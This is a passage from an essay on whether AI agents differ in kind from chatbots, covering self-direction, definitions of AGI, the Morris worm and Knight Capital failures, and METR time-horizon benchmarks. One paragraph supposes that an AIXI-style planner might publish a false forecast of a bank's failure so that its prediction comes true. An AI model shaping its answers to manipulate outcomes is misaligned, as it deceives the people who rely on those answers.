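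The distinction between self-directing and responding systems is clear for a single action, because the software either waits for a person or doesn't. Over a whole run, it is a matter of degree that depends on how many actions need approval and how carefully the person reads the requests. The distinction describes how people have connected a system to the world, which matters a great deal for safety, but it doesn't divide the systems themselves into two kinds.

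### A few lines of code

The case for a mere difference of degree often starts from how easily a programmer can turn a chatbot into an agent:

1. The same model, with the same weights, can run a chatbot or an agent.
2. Only a few lines of code separate the two.
3. Such a small change can't produce a new kind of thing.
4. So chatbots and agents differ only in degree.

The second premise is hardly an exaggeration. The basic tool loop takes fewer than twenty lines of code, and the main loop in Schuurmans's experiment takes eleven, plus a few short functions for reading the model's output.

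But that experiment is a counterexample to the third premise. Adding the loop turned a model equivalent to a finite-state machine into a system that could in principle run any program. The length of a change is a poor guide to its importance, especially when the change creates feedback. For example, moving a microphone a metre closer to its own loudspeaker can make a public address system howl.

The argument also contains an unstated shift from the model, in its first premise, to the whole system, in its conclusion. A lorry can deliver furniture even though an identical engine on a test bench can't. Franklin and Graesser point out that the subroutines of an agent don't have to be agents themselves.

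The argument still shows that the two sorts of system don't need different sorts of model, so if agents are a new kind of thing, the novelty must be in the loop that runs the model. This counts against the idea that agents have a higher form of intelligence, because the loop is trivial and most of the skill is in the model. AutoGPT had much the same loop as today's coding agents but was far less capable.

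One qualification is that developers now train these models for agent work as well as for conversation.

### The regress of triggers

A different argument for continuity looks at how runs begin:

1. Every run of an agent has a trigger outside the model, such as a message or a timer.
2. A system that acts only when something outside triggers it is a responding system.
3. So all agents are responding systems. They just respond to more things, and at greater length.

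The first premise is true of every agent described so far, including those that wake on a heartbeat. The second is doubtful because human actions have triggers too. People get up because the alarm rings or eat because they are hungry, and the hunger has a cause as well. Traced back far enough, these causes always lead outside the person.

This problem goes back at least to Aristotle. In *Physics*, he attributes some of the motions in a resting animal, such as growth and breathing, to the surrounding air and to things that enter the animal, such as food. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025), he thought that nothing could move itself in the strict sense, because a mover and the thing it moves must always be distinct. Yet he still allowed that animals move themselves. In the simplest case, an animal perceives something it wants, its body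 reacts with desire, and it moves towards the object. The object is outside the animal, but the animal's awareness of it starts the movement, and on this account that is enough for self-motion.

Psychologists have run into the same difficulty. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues asked people to lift a finger whenever they liked, and found unconscious brain activity that preceded the conscious intention. *Two Distinctions That Help to Chart the Interplay Between Conscious and Unconscious Volition* (Slors, 2019) discusses Friederike Schüür and Patrick Haggard's criticism of such experiments. If neither outside events nor inner cues can prompt the movement, it seems to need a self that starts things from nothing. One then has to ask what makes that self act, which restarts the regress.

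Brain scans don't show that people can act without a trigger. Early studies found that one area of the brain is more active when people choose a movement freely than when they follow a cue. But *The role of the pre-supplementary motor area in the control of action* argues that the two conditions are badly matched, because the circumstances that determine a free choice are more complicated than a cue. The scans therefore don't show that free and cued movements use separate pathways. Brembs (2010) argues in *Towards a scientific concept of free will as a biological trait* that even animals with small brains don't respond predictably to every stimulus, because their behaviour depends on internal as well as external processing.

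Many psychologists use a more modest standard, calling an action self-initiated if it follows from an internal cue, such as the person's own previous action, the time that has passed or a change of goal. An agent's transcript, timer and checklist provide similar cues, although this similarity isn't evidence either way about whether the agent has a mind.

The existence of a trigger shows very little about whether a system is self-directing. It is more useful to ask whether the system's earlier output determines when it next runs and what it works on. It does if a different output yesterday would have changed the time or subject of today's run, even if people had done everything the same.

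If an agent on a fixed timer had written a different checklist, it would still run at the same time but might work on something else. For an agent that sets its own timer, both the time and the work can change. The condition about people is necessary because a chatbot would otherwise pass. A chatbot's dull reply can delay its next run by a week, but only because the user decides to wait that long before writing again.

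Slors uses a distinction from the philosopher Fred Dretske to show why a trigger doesn't fully explain a response. When someone flips a switch and a light comes on, the flip is the triggering cause, and whoever wired the switch to the bulb is the structuring cause. Suppose a driver gets an expensive fine and resolves to brake at yellow lights. A month later, the driver brakes at one without thinking. The light triggered the braking, but the driver's own decision set up the response. Similarly, a timer triggers an agent's run, but the agent's earlier output may have set that timer. If the timer is a fixed heartbeat, the developer set it.

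This reply has a weakness. Franklin and Graesser ask in passing about a payroll program that calls itself on a certain day of the month. Such a program is easy to write, since its last line can schedule the next run. If that line had produced a different date, the program would have run at a different time, so it passes half of the test. But it always produces the same date, whatever it found in the accounts. When Claude Code picks its own delays, they depend on what it finds. The test becomes much more interesting if it also requires the output to depend on what the system has found out, but then systems can pass it to different degrees.

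### Does agency depend on who is looking?

The most radical argument is that there is no fact about which systems are agents. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had beliefs and desires because this helps us understand and predict it. A chess player takes this stance when asking what a chess program wants to do with its queen. Dennett contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we consider what a thing is made of, and the design stance, in which we consider what somebody built it to do.

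Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, make the argument in more detail. Put in premises, and applied to the question of kinds, it runs as follows:

1. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have goals and adapt its behaviour to them.
2. Whether a system meets any of these conditions depends on a frame, meaning a set of choices about how to describe it.
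3. The choice of frame is arbitrary.
4. So agents and responding systems can't differ in kind in any way that is independent of the observer.

Several good examples support the second premise. If a person explores a room with a stick, the stick could be considered part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could be described as having that goal, and a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Even adaptation depends on the description. A program that follows a fixed rule adapts in the sense that its output changes whenever its input changes, but in another sense it never adapts, because it always does the same thing with the same input.

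Whether an AI agent prompts itself depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. If the system is only the model, it never prompts itself, because every prompt comes from outside. If the system includes the scaffold, a coding agent can prompt itself all night. If it also includes the user, a person and a chatbot together form a self-prompting system. Much of the disagreement over the few lines of code was about where to draw this boundary.

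The third premise is weaker. Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but they also discuss choosing a frame by how well it predicts or explains, and they leave open which principles for choosing are defensible. They describe their argument as purely philosophical and don't offer a formal proof. Facts can also depend on a frame. For example, a passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and both figures are objective.

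Kenton, Kumar and colleagues offer a test that relies less on the observer's judgement in *Discovering Agents* (2022). An agent is, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects on the world. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks it well, but it wouldn't behave differently if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to make a profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

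Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but because of some ice, it ends up on the side it chose only with probability p = 0.75. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, its chance is only 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that p falls to 0.25 and the mouse usually slides the opposite way. The two figures swap, and the mouse does better by going left. If it learns this over repeated trials and changes direction, it is an agent on this test, and the cheese is what it is after. If it keeps going right whatever happens, going right was just a habit.

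A thermostat by itself fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency because it wouldn't adapt if its actions had different effects. If somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say much the same about most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process would have adapted to such a change, but the finished system has a frozen policy and usually won't.

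A language model's weights are frozen too, but the model can learn about a change from its prompt. Suppose a coding agent's edit tool breaks and starts adding new text to the end of a file instead of replacing the old text. A competent agent would print the file, find the old text still there and try another command. Weaker agents might fail, like the 2022 ReAct agent that sometimes kept repeating the same action.

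A chatbot can also pass the causal test. If the user mentions that tables come out as gibberish on their phone, a good chatbot will switch to plain sentences. Someone has to tell the chatbot about the problem, whereas the coding agent can find out about the faulty tool for itself. So the test separates language-model systems from rocks, scripts and thermostats, but not self-directing systems from responding ones.

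The test still depends partly on the choice of frame. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that its result depends on which variables the researcher includes, and Abel and colleagues cite this in support of their own view. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, although he can still walk around his garden. Someone could also insist that a language model's policy is the fixed rule that maps whole transcripts to next tokens, and that this rule never adapts.

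Still, the test is an improvement. Once two people agree on the variables, they can change the effects of the system's actions and see what it does. If they disagree about the variables, they at least know what they disagree about.

### Six cases compared

The table compares six cases on the three properties in "directs itself" and on the causal test. The always-on assistant has standing instructions from its owner and access to timers. The clerk is a person whose job is to answer whatever letters arrive.

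| Case | Self-prompting | Self-starting | Self-directing | Causal test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Only through the room | Only through the room | No | Fails without its designers |
| Scheduled script | No | No | No | Fails |
| Reasoning chatbot | Only within a reply | No | No | Passes if someone tells it what has changed |
| Coding agent | Yes | Not by default | Chooses sub-goals | Passes, and can find out for itself |
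| Always-on assistant | Yes | If it sets its own timers | Interprets standing instructions | Passes, and can find out for itself |
| Clerk answering letters | Yes | Yes, for example with a note to chase a reply | Not as part of the job | Passes |

A thermostat doesn't send itself any text, but its heating changes the temperature it senses next, and so when it next switches on. This is the reason for its first two entries. By those two measures, it is closer to self-direction than a chatbot that can prove theorems. Neither property can therefore be a sign of intelligence, and a difference in kind based on them would put an always-on assistant in the same group as the thermostat.

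The clearest way to divide AI systems is by whether they prompt themselves from one call to the next. Anyone who reads the scaffold's code can see whether it sends the model's output back to the model without waiting for a person. Self-prompting is also the best candidate for explaining other features of agents, such as why their mistakes build up and how they can discover them. If agents and chatbots differ in kind, this is probably the difference, though it lies in the scaffold rather than the model.

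Self-starting is also a fairly sharp distinction, since a system's output either affects when it next runs or doesn't, but it explains less. Knowing that a system might keep running after everyone has forgotten about it is useful, but a payroll script that schedules itself would do that too.

Self-direction comes in degrees, from picking the steps of a task, to interpreting a vague request, to choosing a final goal. It is hard to draw a line between interpreting a request and choosing a goal.

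The causal test gives a clear answer for the simplest systems, such as a script that does the same thing whatever its effects. More capable systems differ by degree, in how many changes they can cope with and how quickly. MacDermott and colleagues list adaptation as one of several dimensions of agency, along with the range of available actions and how consistently a system pursues a goal. They rank a human above a fish and a fish above a thermostat. But AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, pursues its goal more consistently than a human while having far fewer actions to choose from, so not all systems can be ranked on a single scale.

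The example of a clerk who answers letters is the best reason to doubt that responding systems are a distinct kind. At work, she only responds. She doesn't choose which letters arrive, and she may not even choose what the answers say. If she retires and spends her days breeding roses, she goes from responding to directing herself, but she doesn't become a different kind of creature, because "responding" described only her job. She could have bred roses all along, but nobody could have learned that by watching her answer letters. It is equally hard to tell from a chatbot's replies whether the model inside it could do anything comparable, because it has only ever been given messages to answer.

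## Definitions of general intelligence, with and without autonomy

People taking an intelligence test answer questions that someone else gives them. Definitions of general intelligence have differed from early on over whether a machine that did only this could qualify.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that people could use almost anywhere they would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, now at Google DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book of Ben Goertzel's. The definition in that book requires "autonomous self-control", but two accounts of intelligence that Legg later co-wrote, in 2007 and 2026, do not.

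### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collect informal definitions from psychologists and other experts and condense them into one: intelligence is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

The agent, π, is any rule that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action. The environment, μ, is any rule that takes the same history and returns the next observation and a reward, a number indicating how well the agent is doing. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum, Σ, runs over every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward can't exceed 1.

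There are infinitely many such environments, so they can't all count equally. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit environment about one in a million. The weighted sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

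IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. It earns a lot of reward in chess, but chess is only one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue is useless in the others. A crude program that records which action earned the most reward after each observation would score higher. Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Hutter offer a definition of intelligence and leave a practical test for later.

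Legg and Hutter's measure scores an agent only on the reward it earns, so an agent that understood everything but did nothing would score no better than an unintelligent agent that did nothing. They accept that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but its intelligence would be "unobservable". They also criticise tests made up of fixed questions, such as which letter follows a, d, g, j, because success in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator".

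In Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence, the agent and the environment take turns, and the environment goes first. It sends an observation and a reward, and the agent returns one action and waits for the next observation. The environment also sets the goal, because it determines what earns reward. A chatbot fits this scheme if the prompt counts as the observation and the reply as the action. The definition therefore requires agency, since an agent has to adjust its actions to their effects to score highly, but it requires neither self-starting nor generative autonomy. The formula assumes that something will keep giving the agent its next turn, which the scaffold does in a real agent.

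### AIXI's predictor and planner

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical design that no real computer could run. In *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments*, Hutter builds it from two older theories, one of prediction and one of decision.

The predictor considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and averages their forecasts:

ξ(x) = Σ wᵢ μᵢ(x)

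Here μᵢ(x) is the probability that explanation i gives to the sequence x, and wᵢ is the explanation's weight, which is larger for shorter programs. For the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the obvious rule gives 10 as the next number, but Legg and Hutter point out that a more elaborate formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58. The predictor gives 10 a higher probability because the obvious rule has a shorter program. Hutter writes that prediction "means guessing the future, but not influencing it".

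The planner uses these forecasts to choose an action. If a is an action, x an observation with its reward r, t the current turn and n the last one, then

next action = argmax_{a_t} Σ_{x_t} … max_{a_n} Σ_{x_n} (r_t + … + r_n) × ξ(x_1…x_n | a_1…a_n)

Each Σ averages over what might happen, using the predictor's probabilities. Each max takes the best average among the possible actions, and argmax returns the action that achieves it. (Hutter's version minimises losses instead of maximising rewards, which is equivalent.) Without the rewards and the maximising, only the predictor ξ is left, which forecasts what would follow from any actions someone specifies.

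One of Legg and Hutter's examples, a playground slide, shows how much difference the planner makes. On each turn, a player at the bottom can rest or climb. A player who climbs on one turn slides down on the next. Resting on turn k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding gives 2^(−k). Suppose the predictor has learned these rules. On turn 1 it forecasts a total reward of 1/32 + 1/64, or about 0.05, for resting twice, and 1/4, or 0.25, for climbing and then sliding. The table shows the same predictor's results over a whole game with different software around it.

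| What is added to the predictor | What the system does | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Forecasts the result of any move someone asks about | None, as it never moves |
| A rule that takes the larger immediate reward | Rests on every turn | 1/16 |
| A planner that looks two turns ahead | Climbs and slides alternately | 1/3 |
| The same planner, reporting to a person who makes the moves | Recommends climbing | 1/3, if the person always agrees |

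The forecasts are the same in every row. Legg and Hutter would count the planner as part of the agent's intelligence, which seems fair, because it takes some thought to see that a turn without reward can be worthwhile. But the last two systems do the same thinking and differ only in operational autonomy, meaning whether the planner's choice takes effect without a person.

Knowledge is harder to separate from action while a system is still learning. The predictor can't find out what reward sliding brings unless somebody climbs. Legg and Hutter's simplest agents find out by making a random move a tenth of the time, whereas a predictor that never moves depends on records of what others have done. This supports Chai and Railton's view that acting is a way of becoming more intelligent, but once the predictor has learned the rules, it no longer needs to act to know them.

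A system that appears only to answer questions may also be a planner. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) suggests that AIXI should predict optimally if correct predictions earn it reward. On number puzzles, it would then give the same answers as the predictor alone. Suppose someone asks both systems whether a shaky bank will fail this month and publishes their answers. The predictor gives its estimate, but AIXI's calculation also includes the effects of its answer. Because a published forecast of failure could start a run on the bank and so come true, AIXI might forecast failure even if the bank would otherwise have survived. A test can't distinguish the two systems if their answers have no such effects.

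### Definitions that leave autonomy out

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares several prominent definitions of AGI. One criterion is whether a definition makes clear if it requires autonomous goal-setting, excludes it or treats it as a matter of degree. If this is unclear, readers cannot tell whether answering prompts well is enough for a system to qualify as AGI.

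Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) is the only one of these definitions that fully separates autonomy from general intelligence. It grades a system's performance as "emerging", "competent", "expert", "virtuoso" or "superhuman", and separately classifies the system as narrow or general. A third scale, for autonomy, describes how people and the system work together and doesn't affect the other two ratings. A system would get the same ratings for performance and generality whether its owner used it as an adviser or let it run on its own overnight.

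François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at tasks it hasn't prepared for. If two programs become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. ARC-AGI, the definition's practical test, consists of puzzles that people find easy and that memorising doesn't help with. Somebody has to set each puzzle, so a program could get a perfect score without doing anything between puzzles. Aguilera Briones notes that the definition implies, but doesn't state, that a system needn't set its own goals to be intelligent.

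In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a well-tested account of how human mental abilities are related. They test AI systems on the kinds of tasks psychologists give people and combine the results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. These tests cover only how a system responds to the tasks it is given, although well-educated adults also do a lot that nobody asked them to do.

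Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, divide general intelligence into ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. They propose giving the same tasks to an AI system and to a broad sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then profiling the system by the share of people it outperforms on each faculty. They leave a system's propensities (what it tends to do, as opposed to what it can do) for separate tests.

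Their list includes two abilities that sound like autonomy but that a system can show on request. One is setting and maintaining goals. The other is prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the right moment comes, such as buying milk when you reach the shop. An examiner could ask the system to set goals for a new school's first year and then grade them. To test prospective memory, the examiner could tell it to mention milk when the word "shop" comes up, talk about something else for an hour, and then say "shop". A chatbot that never acts unasked could pass because the cue arrives in a message.

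Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system, including its tools, and admit that this makes a model's measured intelligence depend on the software around it. They compare this to concluding that a person with a calculator has become more intelligent. A scaffold can change both a system's score and its autonomy while the weights stay the same, but usually different parts of the scaffold affect each. For example, a search tool may raise the score, while a permission mode determines whether the system must wait for approval before using that tool.

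Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, argue for leaving autonomy out of the definition of general intelligence. They accept that current models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but maintain that "intelligence does not require autonomy". Their example is the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. Will Conner, a reader commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, replies that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them adaptively, and that Chen, Belkin and colleagues barely argue against this view.

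Conner is right that the oracle example mostly restates their position. But the proposed requirement is ambiguous. If "new goals" includes sub-goals, coding agents form them in every run, and an oracle might need them to answer a hard question. If it means only final goals, an oracle that could solve any problem anyone brought to it would still not be generally intelligent. That conclusion needs a further argument that the oracle lacks intelligence and not just initiative.

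### Aguirre's three-part definition

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) makes autonomy part of the definition by reading AGI as "Autonomous-General-Intelligence". To qualify, a system must be highly autonomous (it acts independently), highly general (it handles many kinds of tasks and adapts to new ones) and highly intelligent (it does mental work well). Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that only humans had all three, and he uses the combination to identify the systems he thinks most need restricting.

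The definition assumes that a system can have some of the three properties without the others. If every highly intelligent and general system were also autonomous, there would be no need to list autonomy separately. Aguirre's examples include systems that are general but need constant oversight and systems that are autonomous but limited in scope. Feng and colleagues' calculator agent is an extreme case of the second kind.

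A chatbot that only answers questions can't be AGI under this definition, however good its answers are. The definition is less clear about an agent that waits for a single request and then runs a company for a year. This agent has a lot of operational autonomy, even though it acts only when asked. Aguirre says that the user supplies the goal when a current model does a task, and imagines people telling future agents what to do. This suggests that the agent would qualify. But Aguirre also lists self-direction, meaning developing and pursuing one's own goals, among the capabilities that autonomy would require.

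The same essay also defines "full" AGI as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones. Aguirre says it would do this "autonomously and with no needed help or oversight". The word "needed" means that a system able to work without a supervisor would still qualify if its owner gave it one, so this definition is closer to agentic skill than to operational autonomy.

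OpenAI's founding charter also requires autonomy, defining AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Aguilera Briones objects to such economic definitions because an employer may replace a worker with a system that is cheaper or easier to scale up, even if it cannot think as well as the worker.

| Definition | What counts | Could a system that never acts unasked qualify? |
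|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Reward across all computable environments | Yes, if something keeps giving it turns |
| Chollet | Efficiency at learning new tasks | Yes |
| Levels of AGI | Performance and generality | Yes, with autonomy graded separately |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The mental abilities of a well-educated adult | Yes |
| Burnell and colleagues | Ten cognitive faculties | Yes, if it can set goals on request |
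| Aguirre, three-part version | Autonomy, generality and intelligence together | Not if it only answers questions |

### Is the disagreement only about a word?

A system that answers every question better than any expert but does nothing else could be AGI under Levels of AGI, but not under Aguirre's three-part definition. People who prefer different definitions could still agree about everything the system does. A sceptic might conclude that whether autonomy is separate from general intelligence depends only on the definition, and that no experiment could settle it. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about Levels of AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues, and Chollet, writing that they offer "three quantities" rather than three estimates of the same thing.

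The sceptic is right about the label, but the choice of label can still have large consequences because contracts and laws may depend on it. Aguirre mentions leaked documents that reportedly show OpenAI's contract with Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. A chatbot that acted only when asked could meet that definition if enough people paid for it.

But the distinction between ability and autonomy doesn't depend on the words "intelligence" and "AGI". Without them, we can still ask how well a system does the tasks people set it, and what it does when nobody has set it a task. Aguirre's definition requires an answer to both questions. It differs from the others in what a system must do to be called AGI, but both questions can be asked about a system under any of the definitions.

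A high test score can show how capable a system is, but not whether it directs itself. The examiner always sets the goal by deciding what counts as a good answer, and starts the run by giving the system the question. This is true even of tests in which an agent works for hours and chooses its own steps. A system could get a perfect score whether it stops after the last question, keeps revising its answers, or starts a project of its own.

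Removing the task from the test doesn't solve this problem. In Szeider's experiment, exploring became the task. If an examiner gave no instructions and awarded marks for activity, a brilliant system that waited for a question would fail, and a mediocre one trained to keep busy would pass. Researchers can learn a lot by watching what a system does without a task, but they are observing a propensity. Systems with high scores may still turn out to act unasked nearly always. That would be a discovery about how people build and train them, and it wouldn't follow from any definition of intelligence that leaves autonomy out.

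## Evidence that intelligence and autonomy vary separately

Even if the definition of intelligence leaves out autonomy, the two might always rise together in practice, as height and weight mostly do in growing children. The quickest way to check is to look for real systems that have a lot of one and little of the other. Two of the best examples are older than language models.

### Four combinations

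On 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers over the internet. The Morris worm got in by exploiting flaws in common software, using logins between machines that required no password, and guessing passwords, partly from a built-in list of 432 words. By a rough estimate at the time, it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet.

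On each new machine, the worm checked whether a copy was already running. Morris worried that administrators would stop it by making their machines always report a running copy, so he programmed it to install itself anyway one time in seven. This was far too often, so copies piled up until the machines were almost unusable. Morris and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so congested that the message arrived too late.

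Few programs have had more operational autonomy than the worm. Nobody approved its steps, and even its author couldn't stop it. Yet it could do only one thing, and it couldn't detect that it was ruining the machines it ran on.

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A technician had forgotten to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and orders meant for the new code switched it on. The function broke each customer order into small ones and kept sending them, because an earlier change had disconnected the part that tracked when the order was complete. From 212 customer orders, it made over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.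 During the crisis, staff removed the new code from the other seven servers, which gave those servers the same fault.

OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 show high intelligence with little autonomy. According to Retraction Watch, the company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. People chose the problems, decided what to publish and, the day after posting, withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error.

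OpenAI had released a smaller batch in August. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* covers open problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, or $200 a problem. People then used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it also rewrote each argument in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify.

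A model that solves an open problem from one prompt reasons without help, which shows how capable it is. But this isn't operational autonomy, because a proof has no effect until somebody reads it and decides to use it. An error in the proof would mainly embarrass the people who published it, whereas 45 minutes of errors by Knight's trading software left the firm needing a rescue.

| | Little autonomy | A lot of autonomy |
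|---|---|---|
| **Little intelligence** | A spelling checker, which underlines a word and waits | The Morris worm, Knight Capital's trading software |
| **A lot of intelligence** | OpenAI's mathematics model, with one prompt for most problems | A coding agent that works overnight |

A system can have a lot of autonomy without much intelligence, or a lot of intelligence without much autonomy. But a few hand-picked cases can't show how common each combination is. The two traits could still be correlated, just as height predicts weight fairly well even though many tall people are thin.

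The two unintelligent programs also had a lot of help from their surroundings. The worm ran on a network of similar machines that mostly trusted each other, and Knight's software sent orders to exchanges built to accept them from computers. AutoGPT had a messier job and got stuck. An agent needs less intelligence to make use of its autonomy when other people have already done more of the work for it.

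### Benchmarks give every model the same freedom

One could measure intelligence and autonomy in many systems and calculate the correlation. Many benchmarks now test agents on long tasks with many actions, but they measure agentic skill rather than autonomy, because the testers decide how much freedom the agents have and give them all the same amount.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, gives weak and strong models the same autonomy in its tests. It connects each model to a scaffold with tools, starts six runs on every task, and lets the agent work until it finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens. No person helps or approves anything during a run. Because autonomy is the same for every model, the scores can't be used to tell whether stronger models have more of it.

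Evidence about autonomy has to come from how people use agents, and Anthropic's usage data showed that people gave similar models quite different amounts of freedom. Benchmarks can only test whether agentic skill is separate from the rest of intelligence. This narrower question still matters because people often take a high score on long tasks as a sign that a system is becoming autonomous.

### What METR's time horizon measures

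The best-known measure of agentic skill is METR's time horizon, explained in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

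The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance is 50%. Suppose an agent has a horizon of two hours and β is 0.6. Its chance is then 77% on a half-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour one.

The horizon averages over tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

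METR's time horizon is measured in hours of human work, which indicate how difficult a task is. Many people read it as the time an agent can work on its own, but METR rejects this reading in its list of frequently asked questions. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and need to look up less. METR (2026), written by one of the original study's main authors, describes the horizon as the amount of human labour an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.

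A more skilled agent can spend less time running unsupervised. OpenAI compared two of its models on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes per task, while the newer GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes.

Running for a long time doesn't show that an agent can do long tasks. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. An agent that works through such a list all weekend has shown only that it can do one-hour problems.

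### Current values

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The table shows some of the values since then, including the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026) discusses in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
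|---|---|---|
| o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes | |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought this was much too low. She doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, though, because the test is running out of tasks that are hard enough. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and the human times for many of the long ones are only estimates. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite can show little more about the strongest models of late 2026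 than that they are above its range.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's update to its time horizon plot in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a program can check is still exponential, but models remain weaker on work that needs judgement.

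Outside analysts have found the trend more reliable than individual models' horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, for example on tasks that only a few people attempted. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

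A task's difficulty for an AI doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take two. Raising an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

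The horizon also depends heavily on the type of work. METR found that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, largely because the models were bad at seeing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

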